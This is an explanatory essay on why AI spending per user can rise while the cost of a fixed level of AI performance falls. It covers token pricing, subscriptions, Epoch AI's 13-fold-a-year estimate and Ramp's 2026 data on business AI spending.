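# Why AI spending per user can rise while the cost of a fixed level of AI performance falls

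## What are people paying for when they pay for AI?

People and businesses that pay for AI are usually buying access to a large language model, a program that follows written instructions to answer questions, write computer code and do other work. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year. Customers' bills are not falling nearly that fast, and in *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that the price buyers pay for each completed task had stopped falling over the period for which data exist.

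Both findings can be right, because they concern different prices. Telling those prices apart starts with the unit that providers charge for.

### Tokens

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. In English, a token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, so a 750-word letter is roughly 1,000 tokens. The count also depends on the language and on how the model splits text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states in its *Pricing* guide that Claude 4.7 and later models turn the same text into about 30% more tokens than earlier ones. A customer who moves to one of them at the same price per token therefore pays about 30% more to send the same document.

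Providers quote prices per million tokens, with one price for input (everything the customer sends) and a higher one for output (everything the model generates). In November 2026, Anthropic charged $4 for input and $20 for output on Claude Opus 5.5. Prices can vary far more between one company's models than between input and output. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed its latest models at prices from $10 for input and $50 for output on GPT-6 Astra down to $0.20 and $1.20 on GPT-5.6 Luna.

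Input is easy to underestimate because the earlier questions and answers in a chat go back to the model with each new message. The tenth question in a long chat therefore normally costs more than the first. Text that the model looks up also counts as input. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper about 125,000.

Output is even harder to judge by eye, because users don't see all of it. Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and OpenAI bills the tokens used for this reasoning as output. Each answer can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*. Its sample usage record shows 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning, leaving about 120 words of visible answer. At the $30 per million output tokens that OpenAI listed for its GPT-5.5 model, that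 output would cost about 3.6 cents, including 3.1 cents for reasoning. Customers can use an "effort" setting to make the model reason for longer or shorter. They can also cap the output, but if the model hits the cap while still reasoning, they pay and get no answer.

### By the token or by the month

People pay for AI in two main ways. Developers and many businesses connect their own software to a model through an API (application programming interface), and the provider charges them for the tokens they use. The other way is to subscribe to an app such as ChatGPT or Claude for a flat monthly fee, such as the $100, $200 or $500 listed in OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*.

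Providers sell and bill chat subscriptions and API access separately. OpenAI tells ChatGPT subscribers to set up API payment separately in *Managing billing for ChatGPT and the API platform*, and Anthropic tells Claude subscribers the same in *I have a paid Claude subscription*. A person who uses a chat app at home and an API at work may therefore pay for similar models under quite different pricing schemes.

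A flat subscription fee buys a limited amount of use. Anthropic describes its usage limits as a "conversation budget", and on most of its paid plans one limit resets every five hours and another every week. How quickly a subscriber uses up the budget depends on the length of the conversations, the model, the features used and the effort setting. The factors that determine when a subscriber has to stop are much the same as those that determine an API customer's bill.

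A subscriber who reaches a usage limit has to stop or pay more. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* describes a scheme that lets subscribers continue at pay-as-you-go prices. Some of Anthropic's plans for large organisations charge by consumption from the start. In practice, flat and metered payment overlap, and a company's total AI bill can easily include both.

### The spending identity

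One piece of arithmetic connects the price of tokens to the size of a bill:

*spending per user = tasks per user × tokens per task × price per token*

A task is whatever the user counts as one finished piece of work, such as a translated letter or a repaired program. The equation is true by definition, so it cannot explain anything by itself. It is useful because anyone who claims that spending rose while prices fell must say which other term grew, and by how much. For example, if the price per token halves while tokens per task triple, a user with the same number of tasks pays 50% more.

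The last term must be the average price, after discounts, of all the input and output tokens the user bought. Providers also charge for a few things that do not depend on the number of tokens. Anthropic, for example, charges $10 per 1,000 web searches and $0.08 an hour to run an agent (a system that works through a task in many steps) on its own servers. The simplest way to make the identity balance is to include these charges in the total payment before dividing by the number of tokens.

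An API customer can work out the price per token from token counts and charges, and can work out the tokens used per task by also counting finished tasks. A subscriber normally sees none of these three terms. The fee is the same for ten tasks a month as for three hundred. Claude's settings page shows subscribers how much of their allowance they have used, but that isn't enough to work out how many tokens a task took or what each token cost.

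A subscriber's price per token is the fee divided by the tokens used, so someone who doubles their use of a flat plan halves that price without noticing. The provider can also change it by adjusting usage limits, which Anthropic reserves the right to do at its discretion. The amount of work a fee buys can therefore go up or down while the fee stays the same.

### Five different "prices"

Reports on the cost of AI use the word "price" for at least five quantities, and much of the confusion comes from comparing a change in one with a change in another.

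The list price is the price per token that a provider posts publicly, before discounts. Anthropic's rate card, *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), specifies that a promotional price is not a list price. But OpenAI's September table showed a promotional price for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same column as its ordinary prices, with only a note underneath. A chart of posted prices from both companies may therefore mix list prices with promotional ones.

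The effective price is what buyers paid divided by the tokens they used, across all the models they chose. Discounts lower it below the list price. Anthropic takes 50% off work that can wait for batch processing, negotiates volume discounts case by case, and charges a small fraction of the input price for text that it has recently processed and kept in a cache. In Anthropic's example, a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5.5 with 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens costs $0.58, or $8.92 per million tokens. With 40,000 of the input tokens in the cache, the same session costs $0.428, or $6.58 per million, at the same list prices. The effective price also changes when buyers switch to a more expensive model or when output makes up a larger share of their tokens, even if no provider changes its prices.

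Cost per task is the number of tokens used to finish a task multiplied by the price per token. OpenAI warns customers that a lower price per million tokens may not lower the total, since models differ in how they split text into tokens and in how much they write and reason. Zhu calls the price per token the seller's price and the price per completed task the buyer's price. A customer who needs a translation wants the finished text and cares little how many tokens it took.

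The 13-fold figure describes fixed-performance cost, which is the least anyone would have to pay, using any available model and setting, to reach a chosen score on a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks on which researchers score models. Epoch AI, for example, uses GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. Because the questions stay the same, researchers can compare the cost of reaching the same score at different dates. Roodman and Bye call this cost the "price of thought" and caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Fixed-performance cost includes the number of tokens and their price, so it resembles a cost per task more than a price per token. But it tracks the cheapest method of meeting an old standard, whether or not any customer uses that method.

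Spending per user is total payment in a period divided by the number of users, and the main difficulty is deciding who counts as a user. A company that spends $2,000 a month on AI and has 100 employees, 20 of whom use it, spends $20 per employee or $100 per active user. If 20 more employees start using it and the bill rises to $3,000, spending per employee rises to $30 but spending per active user falls to $75. The same problem arises for a consumer service, which can count only subscribers or all users, many of whom may pay nothing.

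An invented example shows all five together. Nora manages rental flats and uses a model through an API to check leases for faulty clauses. In the first year she checks 100 leases a month. Each takes 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. Her model's list price is $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so each lease costs her 8 cents, 4 for input and 4 for output. On a benchmark of similar leases, her model finds 80% of the faults, and no other model does as well for less.

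A year later, a small new model also finds 80% of the faults, for one cent a lease. Nora instead moves to her provider's best new model, which finds 95% and has the same list price as her old one. It reasons for longer and uses 8,000 output tokens per lease, which would bring the cost to 20 cents. She sends half the leases overnight at half price, which lowers the average to 15 cents. Since the checks are now more reliable, she also runs them on early drafts, and now runs 200 checks a month.

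| Nora's five prices (invented) | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| List price per million tokens, input / output | $4 / $20 | $4 / $20 |
| Effective price per million tokens | $6.67 | $8.33 |
| Cost per task (one lease) | 8 cents | 15 cents |
| Fixed-performance cost (80% of faults, per lease) | 8 cents | 1 cent |
| Spending per user, per month | $8 | $30 |

The cost of the fixed level of performance fell by seven-eighths while Nora's spending nearly quadrupled. She ran twice as many tasks, used 1.5 times as many tokens per task and paid 1.25 times as much per token, so she spent 3.75 times as much. Her effective price per token rose despite the overnight discount because output tokens, which cost five times as much as input tokens, grew from a sixth of her total to nearly half. She could have checked the same 200 leases with the small model for $2 a month. The other $28 paid for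 an increase in performance from 80% to 95%, and whether that is worth it depends on how much a missed clause costs her.

Suppose that Nora had instead done each year's work on a flat plan at $20 a month and stayed within its limits. Her spending would not have changed. Because she used three times as many tokens in the second year, her effective price would have dropped from $16.67 to $5.56 per million, although her bill would not have shown this.

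## What did Epoch AI measure, and how fast is the cost falling?

For Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye calculated the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks at different dates over the past three years. The small model that could have checked Nora's leases for a cent each is the sort of option they looked for. The cost fell by about 47% per quarter on average, or 13-fold a year. Their article summarizes a longer report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026). Tabarrok's *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) credits that report to Emberson and Roodman jointly.

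### The cheapest route to a score

A model's score and cost both vary with how it is run. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier explained that reasoning models do better on many tasks the more a customer spends on running them. Running the same model on an exam several times, with a different effort setting or token budget each time, produces several pairs of cost and score, which form a curve on a chart.

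Huxiu's *当“思考”开始像电一样便宜* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, describes how Epoch AI uses these curves. The researchers draw one for each model and overlay them. For any date and score, they can then read off the lowest cost at which some model, at some setting, reaches that score. They repeat this for a series of dates and fit an average rate of decline to the resulting costs.

In an invented example, an older model is for sale in January and a newer one arrives in July.

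| Effort setting (invented) | Older model, from January | Newer model, from July |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% for 1 cent a question | 62% for 1 cent |
| Medium | 62% for 4 cents | 70% for 2 cents |
| High | 70% for 20 cents | 78% for 15 cents |

In January the only way to score 70% is to run the older model at high effort for 20 cents a question. In July the newer model does it at medium effort for 2 cents. The cost of a 70% score has therefore fallen tenfold in two quarters, or by 68% per quarter. The cost of a 62% score has fallen from 4 cents to 1 cent, or by 50% per quarter, and the cost of a 50% score has not fallen. A customer who always wants the best available answer pays 20 cents in January and 15 cents in July, which is a much smaller drop, but the July answer is better.

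The cost is what the customer pays per question, not what the provider spends, and it reflects how much each model writes. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) says it can fall because a newer model needs fewer tokens or less computing power, or because providers cut prices as their systems become more efficient. Lower profit margins would also reduce it. Nils Lehr, a reader, pointed out in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article that selling at a loss would too.

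Three of the five benchmarks are GPQA Diamond (the PhD-level science exam), FrontierMath (very hard original problems written by mathematicians), and a set of chess puzzles. Roodman and Bye give one range of rates for mathematics and another for games, which implies that the other two benchmarks are a second mathematics test and a second games test. The most likely candidates among the tests Epoch AI runs itself are OTIS Mock AIME (practice papers for an American school mathematics competition) and Mystery Game Puzzles.

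### How fast the cost falls

If a cost falls by 47% each quarter, 53% of it is left after one quarter and about 8% (0.53⁴) after a year. A question that costs a dollar to answer in one January would cost about 8 cents the next. At that rate, the cost halves about every three and a quarter months.

The rate depends on the subject. On game puzzles, costs fell by 39–43% per quarter, or 7- to 10-fold a year. On mathematics, they fell by 50–52% per quarter, or 16- to 19-fold a year. Small differences in the quarterly rate compound over a year. At the slowest rate, work that costs $100 today will cost about $14 in a year, and at the fastest, about $5.

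The rate of decline depends far more on how recently a model first reached the score. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score falls by 66% per quarter, which would be 75-fold if it continued for a full year. Two years later, the cost of the same score is falling by 32% per quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They describe this as half as fast, which is right for the quarterly percentages but understates the difference to a buyer. A year at the first rate would reduce the cost of a $100 job to $1.34, while a year at the second would reduce it to $21.

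One possible explanation, according to Roodman and Bye, is that AI companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance only until competition and better technology drive the price down. That premium is unlikely to last long. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reported that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

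The shape of the curves probably contributes too. In the invented example, the cost of a 70% score fell faster than the cost of a 62% score because the older model could reach 70% only at its most expensive setting. Scores that no earlier model could reach probably often require the most expensive setting, so even a slightly better successor can save customers a lot of money.

The 13-fold figure is too high for many buyers. A firm that was satisfied with what the best models could do in late 2024, and that always switches to the cheapest model that can do the same, should expect its costs to fall by closer to 5-fold a year.

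The cost also falls unevenly. TechSpot reports that the cost of a given result on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. Measuring the trend on FrontierMath alone would have shown almost no decline in spring 2026 and a steep one a few months later. Some unevenness comes from the method, since the cheapest option changes only when a provider releases a better model or cuts a price. Averaging over five benchmarks and many scores smooths out these steps, but a buyer who cares about one kind of task can wait a long time for the next drop. Huxiu treats the 47% as a reasonable central value rather than a constant, which seems right, since the subject rates alone range from 39% to 52%.

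### The 725-fold example

The most striking number in the article comes from GPQA Diamond. Roodman and Bye estimate that OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on it in January 2025 at an average cost of $0.30 per question, and that just under 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004. The exam has 198 questions, so the cost of sitting the whole of it fell from about $59 to about 8 cents. They put the drop at 725-fold. (The rounded costs give 750.)

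This is much faster than Roodman and Bye's average of 13-fold a year. A 725-fold drop in 18 months means the cost fell about 67% per quarter. At the average rate, it would have fallen 47-fold over the same period, to about 0.6 cents per question. Roodman and Bye compare the 725-fold drop to the price of a new car falling from $50,000 to $69. At their average rate, the car would cost about $1,070.

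The example's starting point is also unclear, because either the model's name or its release date must be wrong. Roodman and Bye write that OpenAI released o3 on 31 January 2025, and Tabarrok and TechSpot both repeat the month. But OpenAI released o3-mini that day, a smaller and cheaper model, and did not release o3 until April.

The model was probably o3, judging by the cost. At o3's launch price of $40 per million output tokens, 30 cents buys about 7,500 tokens, a plausible amount of reasoning for a hard science question. At o3-mini's price of $4.40, it buys about 68,000, a lot for a multiple-choice question. If the model was o3, the drop took about 15 months and was steeper than the article suggests.

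On that assumption, both tokens per task and price per token in the spending identity fell. OpenAI's September price list had Luna at $1.20 per million output tokens, about 33 times lower than o3's launch price. The remaining factor of about 22 must come mostly from using fewer tokens. At $1.20 per million, $0.0004 buys no more than about 330 output tokens, so Luna could match the old score with very little reasoning. A customer who set Luna to reason at length would lose much of the saving from using fewer tokens, but would presumably get a higher score.

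TechSpot gives the main GPQA Diamond threshold as 81.25%, while the example uses 75%. Epoch AI may have corrected the 75% for guessing, which would make the two thresholds equivalent. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%, and 81.25% is exactly three-quarters of the way from 25% to 100%.

### The estimate from 2025

Epoch AI had published a similar estimate 18 months earlier, with a much wider range. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025) measured how quickly the price of matching well-known models' scores on six benchmarks fell. The price fell by 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. For GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, it fell 40-fold a year.

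In Epoch AI's published data, GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. A year later, Claude 3 Haiku matched that score for $0.50. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 39% for $0.13 in May 2024, and Phi 4 scored 53% for $0.12 that December. From GPT-4 to Phi 4, the price fell about 310-fold in 21 months, or about 27-fold a year. Epoch AI's published estimate of 40-fold a year is the slope of a line fitted to all the data points, and that line need not pass through the first and last points.

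The upper end of the range is based on little data. The 900-fold figure appears to come from the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, where the trend line runs through only four models: GPT-4o at $7.50 in May 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $6.00 in June, Gemini 1.5 Pro at $2.19 in September and Phi 4 at $0.12 in December. That is a 63-fold drop in seven months, and it would reach 900-fold in a year only if prices kept falling at the same pace. Epoch AI warned that the fastest drops were recent and might not persist. The lower end, 9-fold a year, matches a year and a half of data for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

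The "up to 900-fold" figure is the most extreme case in a range, while the 13-fold figure is an average over many scores, so the difference between them doesn't show a slowdown. The figures also use different units. Epoch AI later described the 2025 finding as a drop in the price per token at an equivalent level of performance. Price per token was a fair measure when most models answered straight away, but not once they began to produce reasoning of different lengths before answering.

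The older data are still useful for the years before 2023. Roodman and Bye say that coarser evidence extends the 13-fold trend back to November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3, which is why they sometimes speak of five years instead of three. In the 2025 data, achieving GPT-3's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, cost $60 per million tokens then. By October 2024 it cost $0.07, a fall of roughly 10-fold a year. That rate is close to the later estimate, though it covers a single score and uses the older unit.

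### Comparison with other technologies

Roodman and Bye conclude that AI seems to be getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology has. They estimate that its cost is falling four times faster than that of DNA sequencing, six times faster than that of computing, 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries and 54 times faster than that of electricity.

"Times faster" here means the number of years the other technology needed to get as much cheaper as AI does in one year. For example, TechSpot reports that battery costs fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024, or about 13% a year. At that pace, a 13-fold drop takes about 18 years. The yearly rates below are calculated from these multiples.

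| Technology | Years to become 13 times cheaper | Average fall per year | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed score | 1 | 92% | 2023–2026 |
| DNA sequencing | 4 | 47% | More than two decades |
| Computing | 6 | 35% | 1940–2001 |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | 13% | 1991–2024 |
| Electricity | 54 | 5% | The century to 1973 |

On these figures, DNA sequencing got as much cheaper in a year as AI does in a quarter.

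As TechSpot points out, the data cover different periods. The computing data stop in 2001, before AI models ran on graphics chips, as most now do, and the electricity data stop in 1973. The AI data begin in 2023, and figures for earlier years are extrapolations. An average over 60 years includes slow stretches as well as fast ones, so it would be fairer to compare AI's three years with the best three years of each other technology.

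Another problem is that a kilowatt-hour was the same product in 1900 and 1973, and customers buy it for its own sake, while nobody buys a 75% score on a science exam. Roodman and Bye accept this, and warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy, including when AI is compared with other technologies.

Still, even the 4.7-fold yearly decline for two-year-old scores is more than twice the average pace for DNA sequencing. AI probably ranks first when compared with long-run averages, but the exact multiples are too uncertain to rely on heavily.

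### Do the benchmarks exaggerate the fall?

Five benchmarks are a small sample, and a different five might have given a different answer. Some researchers using other tests found a slower decline. Zhu estimated that quality-adjusted token prices fell only about twofold a year, and found no recent fall in the price per completed task. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a fixed level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Dichter, at the consultancy CatalystNeuro, used the cost per task measured by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. He estimated in *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* that a given level of performance costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year ago.

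Coding tests give some of the fastest declines. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* (2025) is mainly about WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. Halving every two months amounts to a 64-fold decline per year. The estimated rate can depend heavily on the statistical method. On a second coding benchmark in the same analysis, Aider Polyglot, three standard ways of fitting a line to the data gave halving times of 2.43, 1.41 and 1.03 months, or declines of about 30-fold, 360-fold and 3,200-fold per year. The Aider data cover a short period and leave out many small, cheap models, so this spread is probably unusually large, but it is still a good reason to distrust any single precise rate. The 13-fold figure lies well inside the range of all these estimates.

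Most of these tests set a clear task with an answer that is easy to check. Huxiu argues that real work is different because it depends on unwritten knowledge, vague goals and relationships within an organisation, so cheap intelligence is not the same as cheap labour. Answering that objection would require data on the cost of finished work rather than different exam questions. That cost would have to include failed attempts and the time people spend checking the results.

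A second worry is that models may have been trained on a benchmark's questions and answers, in which case a small, cheap model can get a high score by reproducing memorized answers. Benchmark material has had more time to enter the training data of later models, so the measured cost of a score could fall faster than the cost of the underlying ability. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, because some of its tests were flawed and material from it had leaked into training (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026).

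Zhu found that excluding benchmarks suspected of leakage left the ranking of models almost unchanged but shifted the yearly rate of the quality-adjusted price index by a factor of about 1.6. If Epoch AI's estimate were off by the same factor, the true rate would be about 8-fold or 21-fold, depending on the direction of the error.

Models may have been trained on GPQA Diamond's questions, which have been public since 2023. FrontierMath is a better check because most of its problems are unpublished, although OpenAI, which funded it, has had access to many of them. If leakage explained most of the decline, costs should have fallen much more slowly on FrontierMath than elsewhere, but the rates of decline for mathematics are slightly above the overall average. Leakage may well have inflated the 13-fold figure somewhat, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for the decline.

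Roodman and Bye believe their numbers are reasonably representative but say readers should not take them as exact, and they leave open whether the trend will continue. They have published their data and code, so readers can drop a benchmark and see how the rate changes.

The analysis does not measure the average price of every AI product or task. TechSpot stated this explicitly, but Roodman and Bye did not in their summary. To calculate an average price, researchers would need to know which models customers chose, at which settings and for how much work.

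## Is AI spending per user rising?

AI spending per user is mostly rising at American businesses. Firms that buy AI spent more on it per employee in October 2026 than in the spring, although the heaviest buyers cut back in August and total spending has grown slowly since. For consumers, the trend is unknown because headline revenue and user counts are not enough to determine it.

AI spending per user can rise among employees of firms that buy AI while it falls among people who pay for their own subscriptions or among all users, including those who pay nothing.

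### What firms pay per employee

The most direct evidence on businesses comes from Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and bill payment. Ramp identifies payments to AI companies from the text of its customers' transactions, so its data doesn't depend on managers knowing what their firms use. Its index began with about 30,000 firms and now covers more than 85,000. According to TechInformed, the index counts subscriptions to language models and coding agents, API tokens, and rented computing on graphics chips.

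Each month Ramp publishes spending per employee for the median firm among those that pay for AI, and for the firms that spend the most. These are the figures as Ramp first released them:

| Month in 2026 | Top 1% of firms | Top 10% of firms | Median firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | $7,449 | $611 | $11.38 |
| July | $7,400 | about $650 | $11.95 |
| August | $7,205 | – | – |
| September | $9,568 | $813 | $15.70 |
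| October | about $10,200 | $801 | $16.32 |

The May figures come from Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, and the July figures from PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI*. The August figure comes from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), and the September figures from SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). The October figures come from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026).

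Much of the table's apparent rise in spending at the top, more than a third in five months, comes from revisions to Ramp's figures. Ramp first estimated July spending at $7,400 for the top 1% of firms. A month later it reported that August's $7,205 was nearly 10% lower than July, which implies that it had revised July to about $8,000. By October, its July figure was $9,873. Ramp's sample grew by at least several thousand firms over the same period, which may explain part of the change.

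Comparing two months from the same release is safer. In the June release, spending per employee at the top 1% of firms rose 14.1% in one month. In the October release, it fell 13% in August and then recovered most of the loss, ending September 3.1% below July. In the November release, it rose another 9% in October. Together, the last two releases put spending in October 5% or 6% above July.

Spending at the top 10% of firms rose about 10% in September and was roughly flat in October. At the median firm, it rose 93 cents in October, or about 6%. New buyers probably hold the median down, since most firms start by spending little and the share of Ramp's customers paying for AI rose 12.1 percentage points in the year to September, according to Ramp. Firms that were already buying may therefore have increased their spending by more than the median rose.

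An independent survey also found a rise. In March 2026, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues asked American executives how much their firms had spent on AI in 2025 and expected to spend in 2026. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (2026) reports averages of $1,358 per employee for 2025 and $2,068 for 2026, an increase of about 50%. Firms in professional and business services expected to spend $3,470 per employee in 2026, up 74%, while manufacturers expected their spending to rise from $672 to nearly $900.

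The survey's totals include hardware, training and IT support, so they are not comparable with Ramp's. The 2026 figure is also planned spending, which the executives reported before AI companies cut their prices over the summer. But the survey doesn't share the main weakness of Ramp's data: Ramp's customers are unusually keen on technology.

That weakness matters a lot when estimating how widely firms use AI. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reported that more than half of all businesses paid for AI by September. This is true of Ramp's customers, but InternetUA points out that in a Census Bureau survey updated in August, only 22% of firms said they used AI. Ramp argues that surveys can miss users when the questions are unclear or adoption is moving quickly. Yet Barrero and colleagues, who also used a survey, put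 the share at 78%.

The sources agree more closely on the typical firm's AI budget, which is still small. Ramp's median buyer spends $16.32 per employee a month, or about $196 a year. More than half of the firms that Barrero and colleagues surveyed expected to spend $200 or less. Large companies may spend even less per employee. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the median Fortune 500 company spends well below $100 per employee a year.

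### Who is doing the spending?

About 1% of businesses account for 80% of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. If 56% of Ramp's 85,000 firms pay for AI, the top 1% of those buyers is about 475 companies. Kharazian describes them as mostly venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. SaaStr calculates that one such firm with 100 employees spends about $957,000 a month, as much as 600 median firms of the same size combined.

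Such a small group makes the figures volatile, as Ramp warns, and makes averages hard to interpret. Barrero and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme 1% of answers before calculating their averages. Without that step, their 2026 figure would have been $3,108 per employee instead of $2,068.

Spending per employee also rises when a firm gives AI to more of its staff, and it can include the cost of AI used by people who are not employees. For example, a start-up with ten staff that builds its product on Claude pays for the tokens its customers use, and Ramp's method would divide the whole bill by ten. This probably explains some of the highest figures.

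Customer support is another example. Its share of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian thinks the money may be going to chatbots. If so, the firm's customers are using the AI, and the bill grows with the number of questions they ask rather than the number of staff.

Engineering teams still account for 72% of that spending, so the average across all employees understates spending per programmer. Stanford Computer Science's *AI Spend Index* covers 352 companies and reports a median of $356 per developer per month, a mean of $2,570, and a maximum of $66,635. Companies contribute their own data to see how they compare with others, so they may not be typical, and the index doesn't show whether spending is rising.

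According to SaaStr's account of a stock-market filing by Anthropic, employers paid an average of less than $75 a month for each Claude Enterprise user who did not use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. For the top 5% of those who did use it, they paid about $1,500 each, roughly 20 times as much. A firm's spending per employee could therefore rise sharply because a few programmers started using agents, even if spending on everyone else stayed the same.

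Most business use of AI still seems to depend on people being at work. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found in Ramp's data that businesses' token use is stable through the working week and falls sharply at weekends, as their card spending does, and that the weekend share of token use is not growing. This is evidence against SaaStr's claim that most of the leading AI companies' revenue comes from a few hundred firms with agents running around the clock. If SaaStr were right, spending per employee would mean little, because the software would be working without the staff.

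Changes in how firms pay for AI may also have contributed to the rise. Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) describes a shift from fixed fees per seat to volatile per-token billing. If a firm switched in early 2026, just as its programmers took up agents, its spending would have risen much faster than before, when only its staff's use was driving the increase.

### The slowdown since August

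Roytburg (2026) reported in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that the effective price Ramp's customers paid fell 41%, from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 by early September. At the new price, a firm would have to use about 69% more tokens to spend as much as before.

Ramp's price series covers spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, and its reported peak varies slightly between sources. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reports a peak of $1.22 in late February and a 48% fall by late October. A separate index from the data company Silicon Data fell 54% from its own peak in late May, so the decline is not limited to Ramp's sample.

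Kharazian told Roytburg that the price fell partly because AI companies cut their prices and partly because customers moved to cheaper models. Frontier models' share of usage dropped from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. Some of this shift came from company policy. Amazon and Meta had scrapped internal leaderboards of token use in May, and by September Kharazian was hearing of firms that made cheaper models the default for their staff.

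Until the summer, usage grew fast enough to raise token spending despite falling prices. In August and September, usage kept rising, but only enough to offset the falling prices, so spending stayed flat. Kharazian told Phillips this had not happened before.

Firms that cut their spending in August may still have used more AI. Between 1 August and early September, the effective price fell 38% at OpenAI, to 48 cents, and 22% at Anthropic, to 90 cents. If the price a firm pays falls 22% and its bill falls 13%, it has bought about 12% more tokens. A lower bill in August is weak evidence that these firms had lost interest in AI.

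Holidays are another possible explanation. InternetUA notes that much of the industry takes August off. It also notes that the share of Ramp's customers paying for AI barely grew from August to October 2025 before picking up again. The partial recovery at the top 1% of firms in September fits this explanation.

SaaStr doubts that holidays can explain much of the slowdown in Anthropic's growth. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, after rising by $6.8 billion in the second. The shortfall was about 8% of the quarter's revenue. The only seasonal dip with data behind it, at Christmas, cut spending by about 20% for two weeks, or roughly 3% of a quarter's spending. To explain the shortfall, the August break would have had to cut spending by about two and a half times as much. Lower prices are more likely to be the main cause, and Kharazian also attributes the slowdown mainly to them.

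In October, total AI spending by Ramp's customers rose 1.65% to a new peak. Spending on OpenAI tokens grew 2.1%, and spending on Anthropic tokens grew 0.5%. Over roughly the same month, the average price per million tokens fell 21%. These figures imply that businesses bought roughly 28% more tokens in a month and paid about 1% to 2% more in total.

In the week ending 23 October, token spending was 8.9% higher than in the same week of September, according to Ramp's index page. That is several times the growth for October as a whole, so a single week's rise or fall is weak evidence of the trend.

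Frontier models' share of spending also recovered slightly in October, from 67.7% to 69.5%. These figures are much higher than the 45% for September because that was a share of usage, not spending. If both measures cover the same models, frontier tokens cost on average about two and a half times as much as other tokens, so small changes in the mix of models can have a large effect on a firm's bill.

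At the end of November, Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that AI usage had surged while spending had slowed sharply because of the price cuts. Spending was still at a record level in October, so only its growth had slowed. Kharazian told Phillips that the firms using AI the most were slowing down the fastest. That fits August and a comparison with the spring, when spending per employee at the top 1% of firms rose 14.1% in a month. It doesn't fit October, when those firms increased their spending per employee faster than the median firm or the top 10%.

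AI spending could rise or fall. Kharazian (2026), in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, expects cheaper models to push it down and expensive image and video models to push it up. So far, firms mostly use image and video models for marketing and advertising. AI use in customer service is growing faster, but it can often rely on cheap, quick models, so it may add many tokens without much spending.

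### Why revenue growth is not enough

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times the $1.4 billion that Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports for a year earlier. This growth alone doesn't show that the average customer spent more.

Suppose a provider has 100 customers who each pay $50 a month. A year later, those customers each pay $60, and 300 new customers each pay $10. Revenue has grown by 80% and every original customer is paying more, but average spending per customer has fallen from $50 to $22.50. Someone who knew only the revenue could not tell whether the average had risen or fallen.

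Customers also move between providers. In October, 56.8% of Ramp's businesses paid for AI, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, so at least half of the firms paying for AI bought from both. When one of these firms moves its programming work from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic's revenue per customer rises even if the firm's total AI bill stays the same. Kharazian told Phillips that a new model can shift billions of dollars of business spending from one provider to another.

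New customers alone are unlikely to explain Anthropic's recent growth. In Ramp's June release, 41% of businesses paid Anthropic, and in September 43.8% did. If the sample size stayed constant, that would be about 7% more customers, while Anthropic's revenue rose 47% between the second quarter and the third. The comparison is loose because Ramp covers only American businesses and Anthropic also sells to consumers and abroad, but the gap is wide enough that revenue per business customer very probably rose between the spring and the late summer.

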